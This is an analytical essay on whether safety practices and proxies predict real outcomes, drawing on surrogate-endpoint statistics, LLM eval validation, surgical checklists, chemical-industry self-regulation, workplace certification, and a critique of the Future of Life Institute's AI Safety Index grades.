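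A treatment can improve patients' average score and still increase deaths. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with a low score die, compared with 10 per cent of those with a medium score and 8 per cent of those with a high score. Without treatment, all 1,000 patients have a medium score and 100 die. Treatment raises 900 of them to a high score and drops 100 to a low one. The average score improves a great deal, but 112 patients die instead of 100. An AI developer could likewise report that a model's average safety score has gone up and miss that its rare worst answers have become worse.

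### Combining several proxies

If one proxy misses some of a treatment's effects, several together may miss fewer. In *The surrogate index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine short-term proxies into a single index for estimating long-term effects. In its simplest form, such an index is a forecast. Researchers take older data on people whose proxies and outcomes they both know, and fit a formula such as

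predicted outcome = w₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

They then measure the proxies in a new experiment and compare the average forecast for treated and untreated people. They estimate each proxy's weight from the older data, so they don't have to guess it.

This only works if the old relationship between proxies and outcome still holds in the new experiment. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) states the assumptions for a related method, in which an AI model forecasts patients' outcomes from medical measurements taken before and after treatment. One assumption, comparability, is that without treatment the same measurements imply the same outcome in the old and new groups. Another, surrogacy, is that the treatment doesn't alter that relationship, so its whole effect on the outcome must show up in the measurements.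 Surrogacy is close to Prentice's idea of full capture, but with many measurements instead of one.

Dean and colleagues consider neither assumption testable without observing treated patients' outcomes. An AI model that forecasts heart failure very accurately in untreated people may fail to capture a new drug's effects. Researchers can use even a few observed outcomes to correct the forecasts. Without any outcomes, they can still test a further requirement, that the new measurements resemble some in the old data. An index trained on chatbot incidents would have trouble meeting this requirement if developers switched to agents that act for hours without supervision.

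More proxies would probably not have helped much in CAST. An index that combined extra beats with fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks would still have favoured the drugs, because they greatly reduced the extra beats and the trial found no difference in the other measures.

### A trial-level test for language models

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Companies usually score a change to such a product with offline tests, or evals, before users see it. They check an eval by comparing its scores with human judgement. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asked whether a change that raises the eval score also improves outcomes for real users.

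Each product change is analogous to one drug trial. The eval measures the change's effect on the surrogate, and an A/B test, which randomly shows users the old or the new version, measures its effect on the outcome. With enough past changes, a company can estimate how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome, and then decide whether to release the next change, drop it or run an A/B test.

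Both effects come from limited samples, and the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's model,

observed R² = kₛ × kᵧ × true R²

where kₛ and kᵧ are the shares of the variation in the measured effects that are real, for the eval and the outcome. In an invented example about a customer-support assistant, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5 and the true R² is 0.6, so the company would observe only 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement noise from the total variation.

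Even with a fairly good eval, the company in this example can decide on few changes from the score alone. If it accepts at most a 10 per cent chance that a released change does not help users, the score has to rise by at least 2.94 percentage points for the company to release a change without an A/B test. About 14 per cent of changes meet that threshold, and the company can safely drop another 6 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent still need an A/B test.

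Schultzberg took real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of 32,487 experiments in which an American media site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained from a part of the archive set aside for exploration. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rated each headline five times for how clearly it described what readers would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

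The measurements were precise, but the ratings explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the effects on clicks (corrected R² = 0.023). Under the method, the site could release a new headline without an A/B test only with a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines needed a test. Schultzberg also split the experiments into ten types of headline change and found no clear relationship in any of them, though each type had at most 27 experiments.

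A weak link is unsurprising here, because a headline that withholds information can attract more clicks than a clear one, a mismatch Schultzberg acknowledges. The language model only judged headlines, and the experiments did not test changes to a language-model product. The study therefore demonstrates a method for validating evals on real data, but does not show how well the evals AI companies use predict results with users. The method also depends on effects following a bell-shaped distribution. When Schultzberg simulated a hidden minority of changes that followed a different pattern, 26 per cent of releases failed to help users, although the method is meant to limit that share to 10 per cent.

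A company that relies on the eval to release changes without A/B tests also stops learning how those changes affect users. Schultzberg simulated developers who learned to raise the eval score without helping users, and about 31 per cent of releases then failed to help. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in 1.7 per cent of simulated runs. Running A/B tests on a random 40 per cent of the changes that had passed the eval revealed it in 96 per cent.

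### What a trial of an AI safety practice would be

A developer could randomly select half of its next 40 model releases for four weeks of outside testing and give the others its usual checks. The surrogate could be the share of dangerous requests that a released model still answers in a standard test, and the outcome could be the number of serious incidents with that model in the following year. This would be a real trial of outside testing, but it would give researchers only one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, which together make a single point on the graph. They would need perhaps dozens of such trials to learn whether the standard test predicts incidents.

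When the safety practice is itself the surrogate, the treatment has to be something that makes companies adopt the practice, such as a law or a foundation's campaign. If the practice is outside testing, the surrogate is how much of it companies do as a result. Researchers would ask whether the laws and campaigns that increased testing most also reduced harm most.

Researchers instead have about nine companies that chose to adopt many of the same practices around the same time. If all nine begin outside testing in the same year, there is no untreated group. Comparing the years before and after doesn't help much, since the models also become more capable and gain more users. If only some companies adopt the practice, confounding by exposure can distort the comparison. Companies also copy each other, so their decisions to adopt a practice are not independent.

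Nine companies would be a small sample even if each had run its own perfect randomised trial. If the observed correlation between the two sets of effects were 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.93. The trial-level R² could then lie anywhere between almost zero and 0.87, so the practice could be anything from a worthless surrogate to an excellent one.

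Rare outcomes make R² even harder to estimate. If only 5 per cent of the variation in measured effects on serious incidents were real and the rest chance, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.03, even with a perfectly measured surrogate. Subtracting the noise would not make the estimate reliable. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, corrected estimates of a true R² of 0.5 were typically off by almost 0.3 when the noise was twice as large as the real variation, and in this example the noise would be 19 times as large as the real variation.

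Combining different practices and kinds of company to get more data points can create a false relationship. In an example from Schultzberg, the surrogate predicts nothing within either of two groups, but one group has higher average effects on both measures, so the combined R² is 0.81. Pooling well-run and badly run AI companies could produce the same error. Selection could also mislead researchers, because developers release only the models that passed their internal checks. Schultzberg found that when a record included only changes that had passed an earlier screen, the corrected R² could be 1 when the true value was 0.6.

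The ovarian cancer study suggests a more promising way to get more data points: comparing treatments within each centre. An AI company could give randomly chosen groups of users a stricter fraud filter and count confirmed scams in each group. By repeating this for dozens of changes to the filter, it could learn whether better scores on its internal fraud test predict fewer scams. The results would not extend to biological weapons attacks. Forecasters still rely on expert estimates for those, and a clean red-team result shows only that a few testers failed to find a problem.

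Some practices cannot vary between users. Whistleblower protection, for example, covers a company's whole staff. A regulator could introduce it at one company after another in random order, but with nine companies that would be a single small trial, which would add at most one point to the graph.

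## Surgical checklists and chemical-industry codes

Many hospitals and chemical companies have adopted safety practices, and they keep records of deaths, injuries and emissions. Researchers can therefore compare adoption with these outcomes directly instead of using a surrogate. The results are hard to interpret because hospitals and companies usually choose whether and when to adopt a practice, and those that adopt it may differ from the rest in other ways.

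### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, check that the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital recorded outcomes for patients in a few of its operating rooms, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for the next patients. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 per cent of 3,955, and major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

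The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this risk. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this rules out only the effect of being watched directly. The hospitals were also willing participants, each with a local investigator in charge and managers who supported the project.

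Haynes and colleagues measured part of the practice as well as the outcome. They recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. Here are the three hospitals where that share changed least and the three where it rose most:

| Hospital | Patients with all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
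|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 8 | 0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Hospitals that improved more on the measured steps did not see larger falls in complications. This is partly because "all six" is a crude measure. Hospital 5 scored zero both times because its staff almost never assessed patients' airways, one of the six steps. But the share of its patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Hospital 1 is harder to explain, because its staff were already doing nearly everything on the list. Its improvement may have come from the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or from something unrelated to the checklist.

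### The mandate in Ontario

Many health services adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations in total.

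The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths, but six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Success stories from single hospitals can therefore mislead. If thousands of hospitals introduce a checklist, many will improve by chance, and those hospitals are the most likely to publish their results.

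Atul Gawande, whose team had helped develop the checklist, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to detect a realistic benefit. A fifth of the operations were on eyes, for example, and hardly anyone dies from eye surgery. Urbach and colleagues thought the study's size could not explain why they did not find the large effects reported in earlier studies.

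Both have a point. Ontario's 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, but not with a reduction of almost half, like the one in the eight hospitals. Gawande cites a programme in American veterans' hospitals that lowered deaths by 18 per cent, and an effect of that size lies just inside the interval.

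Some critics overinterpreted the figures. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor and three co-authors took a p-value of 0.07 to mean 93 per cent confidence that about 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. That p-value actually means that if the checklist had no effect, there would be a 7 per cent chance of a difference at least this large. A second model in the Ontario study gave a p-value of 0.13.

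### Reported use and real use

The dispute was also about whether surgical teams in Ontario had used the checklist at all. For each operation, a coordinator, often a nurse in the room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Hospitals reported 92 per cent compliance in the first three months and at least 98 per cent after that. Taylor and his co-authors objected that nobody audited these figures. They wrote that at Urbach's own institution, where Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief, colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons to take the checklist seriously.

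Observers in other places have found much lower compliance than Ontario's hospitals reported. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, cites a British study in which teams complied with the checklist before surgery in 55 per cent of cases and after surgery in 9 per cent. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports that trained observers visited ten hospitals that described the checklist as standard practice and found that teams often did not fully comply. Lucian Leape, a prominent patient-safety researcher, concluded that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used".

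He may be right, but nobody measured checklist use in Ontario, so the explanation is a guess. Its two best-known supporters, Leape and Gawande, were also committed to checklists. Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), and Gawande was defending his own team's work. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to the critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few people had considered that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies suggested. Ontario's hospitals had already been required to mark the site of the operation and check the patient's identity, and they had monitored oxygen levels during surgery for decades. The claimed effect was also larger than the combined effect of everything on the list.

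Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. His objection is fair if the question is whether using the checklist saves lives. But the study does measure the effect of requiring hospitals to adopt a checklist and report their compliance, which is what a health minister needs to know. Even if accurate, the reported compliance rates varied too little to identify the hospitals where patients were most likely to die. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent.

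Measuring how fully teams use the checklist doesn't settle whether it saves lives either. In one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77 per cent for patients whose teams completed it, did not fall for those whose teams completed part of it, and rose by 57 per cent for those whose teams did none of it. These differences may partly reflect which patients were treated without the checklist, since teams are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

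An invented example shows how much this alone can mislead. Suppose a hospital does 900 planned operations with a 1 per cent risk of death and 100 emergency operations with a 10 per cent risk. Teams complete the checklist for 600 of the planned operations and 20 of the emergencies, and it has no effect.

- With a completed checklist, 8 of 620 patients die (1.3 per cent).
- Without one, 11 of 380 patients die (2.9 per cent).

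The useless checklist appears to cut deaths by more than half. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the apparent harm from skipping the checklist in the Dutch hospital.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and made participation a condition of membership.

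The codes left companies a lot of freedom, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. A company could comply by designing a cleaner production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

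Supporters of this kind of self-regulation argue that companies can influence each other without formal penalties, because managers are embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings and learn from companies that have solved the same problem. Critics expect careless companies to join to improve their reputation and do little. King and Lenox add that a common code can make companies look alike, which makes it harder for the public to put pressure on the worst.

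King and Lenox tested these predictions in 2000 against data on toxic emissions. In one model, they compared members with non-members and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. In another, they looked at changes in a plant's membership and found no statistically significant effect. But few plants had changed status, and the data on production were poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

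Gamper-Rabindran and Finger repeated the test in 2013 with 2,735 plants that 1,523 firms owned between 1988 and 2001. They measured each plant's air pollution per employee, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. In the 1990s this figure fell by an average of 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and 2.6 per cent at the others. This comparison alone can't show whether Responsible Care caused the faster fall, because members and non-members differed in size, technology and location, and a dirty plant may have more easy improvements left to make.

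To separate the programme's effect from the traits of the companies that join it, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because Dow has to do some of the required work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the programme, even though it faced no local pressure. A change in that plant's emissions is then more likely to be an effect of membership. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

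With this correction, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher, which would cancel more than a year of the average improvement across all plants. The method assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey doesn't make one in Louisiana cheaper, for example through shared technology. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption, but statistical tests can't prove it. The number of employees is also an imperfect measure of output.

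*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, a companion paper by the same two economists, found that membership in Responsible Care did substantially reduce accidents at chemical plants. One possible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to follow the codes on process safety, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. So a practice can predict one safety outcome but not another, even within a single programme.

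The trade association later added outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the association's response to Lenox's research: a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and a new security programme included third-party verification. A later article in Chemical Processing praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing but gave no figures on emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, so they can't show whether the new checks made a difference. Their conclusion that governments shouldn't yet rely on programmes without certification or penalties is reasonable, but adding either might not have fixed this one.

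### Certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. Unlike the early Responsible Care, it let outside auditors certify workplaces. The auditors checked whether a workplace had a system for finding hazards, training staff and investigating accidents. They did not require a particular injury rate, so a workplace could pass and still have many injuries.

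Certified workplaces might be safer than others because safe workplaces may be more likely to seek certification, which is a selection effect, or because certification itself may make them safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tried to measure the two effects separately in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), using injury records that American employers supply to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that obtained certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses before they were certified, and afterwards they had about a fifth fewer cases than would have been expected without certification.

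Suppose a typical workplace has ten injuries a year and one that is about to seek certification has eight. If certification then cuts injuries by a fifth, to 6.4, the certified workplace has 3.6 fewer injuries than the typical one. Selection accounts for 2.0 of that difference and certification for 1.6.

A buyer choosing between suppliers can use the whole difference between certified and uncertified workplaces, but a regulator who makes certification compulsory can hope for only the 1.6. The effect might be even smaller, because the workplaces that volunteered may have been the ones most ready to benefit.

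The main threat to the causal estimate is that companies may make other safety improvements around the time they are certified. A new manager who cares about safety may seek certification and replace dangerous machines in the same year, and the estimate will then attribute the effect of the new machines to certification. Injury counts also come from employers, and a company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to record fewer injuries. As the Texas City explosion showed, a lower injury rate is also weak evidence of a lower risk of explosion.

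Selection can also draw in companies that are likely to do worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's comparison of their methods suggests that companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they found it harder to cut pollution. They may have joined for help or for the programme's reputation.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan offer an explanation for practices that spread widely without reducing harm. They use "safety work" to mean what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings, training and paperwork, and "the safety of work" to mean whether people who do dangerous jobs are protected from harm. They argue that there is often little evidence that more safety work makes work safer, though many organisations assume it does.

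On their account, safety work survives because it is useful to the organisation in other ways. It lets people show that they care about safety, satisfies regulators and customers, and keeps the safety department's own procedures running. Some of it also changes the physical conditions of work, for example when an inspection leads someone to repair a machine guard. Only this last kind protects workers directly, and an organisation can do a great deal of the rest without it, even if nobody is being cynical.

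This distinction fits Ontario quite well. A nurse who ticks a box while the surgeon prepares to operate has met the ministry's requirement and completed the hospital's figures. But if the surgeon has not told the team how much blood the patient may lose, the team is no better prepared for heavy bleeding. The distinction also fits the pollution code, which counted an annual report signed by the chief executive as progress. However, these cases only illustrate a theory about organisations and do not test it. Ontario's result would look the same if teams had used the checklist conscientiously and it had made little difference.

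### Depth of use, verification and sanctions

The best-supported condition for a real effect is that people change how they work and don't just complete the form. The veterans' programme that Gawande cites gave teams a day of training, and deaths fell by 18 per cent across 74 hospitals compared with hospitals outside the programme. To join a Michigan project against bloodstream infections, hospitals had to send a letter of commitment from their chief executive and appoint a team that included a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader. They then trained and collected data for five months before they began. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use at the start to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

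Scotland introduced the surgical checklist over several years, with local champions and continuing support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of more than five million hospital admissions there, in which mortality after surgery fell by 36.6 per cent in relative terms. Death rates did not fall similarly among patients who had no surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the other measures. Similarly, the training at the veterans' hospitals might have saved lives without any checklist.

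Randomised trials could settle this, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes only two. In India, researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died with the checklist, but the total complication rate was no lower. In Norway, two hospitals introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, and complications fell. But the researchers left out the 25.6 per cent of operations in which teams had not followed the checklist. This loses much of the benefit of randomisation, because those operations may have been the riskiest, as in the Dutch hospital.

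The evidence for outside verification is weaker. Workplaces with audited certificates had fewer injuries afterwards, and Responsible Care without audits did not reduce pollution. But these programmes dealt with different harms in different industries, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without outside verification. A better test would compare audited and unaudited versions of the same programme. There is firmer evidence that verification can show whether people are doing what they report. The observers in Colorado and Britain checked this, and such checks would be just as useful for AI companies' voluntary commitments.

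The case for sanctions rests mostly on theory. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, leading in one case to a shutdown order. This shows that an industry body can have power over its members, but not that the power prevented accidents. Nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

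Leape opposed making the checklist compulsory before hospitals normally used it well. Ontario put pressure on hospitals by publicly reporting their compliance but did not check their answers, and reported compliance rose from 92 to at least 98 per cent within months. Given Campbell's warning about indicators under pressure, we would expect such a rise even if surgical teams had changed nothing.

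## The AI Safety Index and other company scorecards

Like Ontario's hospitals, AI companies supply much of the evidence about their own safety work. Several organisations turn that evidence into public grades. The best known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth since November 2024 and the latest listed on the institute's home page. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only one of which directly concerns harm that has already happened.

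### How the institute produces the grades

1. Staff choose the companies. They used a leaderboard of model capabilities from 11 April 2026, checked who was still investing in frontier models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time but stayed in for one more edition.
2. They choose the indicators and sort them into six domains. This time they kept all 35 from the December 2025 edition and added two.
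3. They collect evidence from company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and they send each company a survey. They stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, so the grades take no account of the agent break-ins of July.
4. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance read the evidence. Each gives the companies letter grades in the domains that match their expertise, and decides how much each indicator should count.
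5. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
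| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

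The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in the new edition, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. One passage of the new edition still calls the 2.28 a C+. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65.

### From pledges to outcomes

The 37 indicators can be sorted by the five links between a pledge and an outcome:

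| Link | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 3 | Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; signing the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit; endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now |
| Published rule | 9 | Safety frameworks (4); whistleblowing policy (2); strategy for existential safety; company structure; the document that sets out how a model should behave |
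| Practice carried out | 20 | Testing and bug bounties (6); communication with the public and governments (6); safety research and internal monitoring (3); protection against fine-tuning; watermarks; privacy; military work; treatment of whistleblowers |
| Effect on behaviour | 4 | Four sets of benchmarks |
| Outcome | 1 | Major safety incidents and the company's response |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The indicator on incident reporting, for example, covers promises to report as well as actual reports. But reclassifying a few indicators would not change the overall pattern, in which 32 of the 37 do not go as far as measuring the model's behaviour. Six of the 20 practices consist of disclosing information, such as publishing a chatbot's standing instructions or answering the institute's survey.

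If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, practices would make up 51 per cent of the overall score, published rules 35 per cent, benchmarks 7 per cent, pledges 5 per cent and incidents just under 2 per cent. The real shares are unknown because the reviewers set their own weights, which the institute does not publish.

### The Current Harms domain

All of the behaviour and outcome indicators are in the Current Harms domain. Most of the domain's nine indicators don't measure safety outcomes, although the Future of Life Institute describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four are benchmarks, which measure how a model responds to test questions. One of them, AIR-Bench, uses 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories to measure how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. A refusal in a test is evidence about the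 model's behaviour, but answering would not have harmed anyone. Four more indicators concern company practices, such as adding watermarks to AI-generated images.

Only the indicator on major safety incidents, new in 2026, covers harm to real people. Reviewers' comments suggest that it affected the grades. Google got a C and xAI an F, even though xAI's Grok 4.3 tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the published averages for three of the four benchmark sets and did better on the fourth. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. But xAI also got an F in this domain in December, before the institute added the indicator.

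The other addition, on military use, covers which military work a company accepts and what rules it sets for that work. These are practices, though reviewers can also consider any harm that resulted. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, partly because of a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts, so it is unclear whether reviewers held them to the same standard.

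More companies' grades rose than fell in this domain after the index began counting incidents and military work, even though the institute describes the first half of 2026 as a time of sharply rising real-world harm. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), four companies went up (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), two went down (Meta and DeepSeek) and two stayed the same. The models, the indicators and one member of the panel had all changed since December, so the grades can't show what difference counting incidents and military work made.

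The incident indicator is also hard to compare across companies. It combines the harm that occurred with how well the company responded, and some of the evidence comes from lawsuits that no court has decided. Companies with more users will probably face more lawsuits even if their products are equally safe. Reviewers may allow for this, but the indicator does not measure incidents per user.

The benchmark results have gaps and inconsistencies. Meta's model had no results on any of the four sets, so its D- must be based on other evidence. Gemini scored zero on one of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, but its published average of 0.87 excludes that score. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, the second lowest of the eight. Gemini may simply have answered in the wrong format, since that test accepts only exact matches. Google's AIR-Bench average is listed as 0.77,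 although the four scores beneath it are all between 0.81 and 0.85.

The institute acknowledges the domain's main weakness, which is that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate harm. It quotes a reviewer who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and it plans to cover more hard-to-measure harms, such as the effects of AI on education.

### Disclosure mistaken for safety

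A company that does good safety work in private can look the same on a scorecard as one that does none. If one company runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities and describes nine in detail, while another runs twenty and describes two, the first would probably get the better grade for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

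This disclosure bias also affects what the index covers. The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It considers it critical that companies protect their models' weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, but it can't assess how much they invest in this because they rarely disclose it.

The reliance on public documents may lower Chinese companies' grades the most. Chinese rules require developers to file their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments before release, and little of this may become public. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the rules and lets them decide how to weigh it. But according to that summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so unpublished filings probably don't account for all of the Fs in risk assessment.

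Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its own staff's use of its models. It said that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that it assess risks earlier. The companies that did not explain this did not receive the same recommendation.

The institute also cannot verify what companies disclose, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

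Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the survey, including all three with failing grades. Their silence may well reflect poor safety work, but it also lowers their grades by itself, because reviewers have less evidence and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The index is therefore poor evidence that secretive companies are less safe.

### Reviewers, averages and ranks

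The grading instructions for risk assessment combine practices with results. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible tests and uncontrolled harm. A company that tests its model thoroughly and finds it dangerous fits neither description, so two reviewers could reasonably give that company very different grades.

With so few reviewers, one such disagreement can move a score. If four people grade a domain and one of them gives a company a B instead of a D, the domain score rises by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but it could not lift OpenAI above Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. It acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgements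 and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

The equal weight of the six domains is also a choice. Suppose a reader cares mainly about present-day harm and gives Current Harms half the weight and each of the other domains a tenth. If O is the published overall score and H is the Current Harms score, the new score is

0.5H + 0.1(6O − H) = 0.6O + 0.4H

The institute publishes H only as a letter. It seems to round scores down to the nearest letter, as Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though a B- starts at 2.7. A D- then means a score from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and a C- one from 1.7 to just under 2.0. This is enough to work out a range for each company in the middle of the table:

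| Company | Published score | Score with Current Harms at half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.07–1.19 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.21–1.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.20–1.32 |

Meta falls from fourth place to sixth, whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their places. The index is therefore better evidence that these three are ahead of the others on its criteria than of which company comes fourth.

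Averaging also lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing raises its overall score, but publishing more about a model does not help anyone control it. Ulurmak and Kurban advise reporting different aspects of safety separately, which would avoid this problem. Readers can follow that advice by using the domain grades and ignoring the total.

### "An unreliable proxy"

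One of the institute's main findings is that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial and political conduct. It concluded that this mismatch makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the report as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

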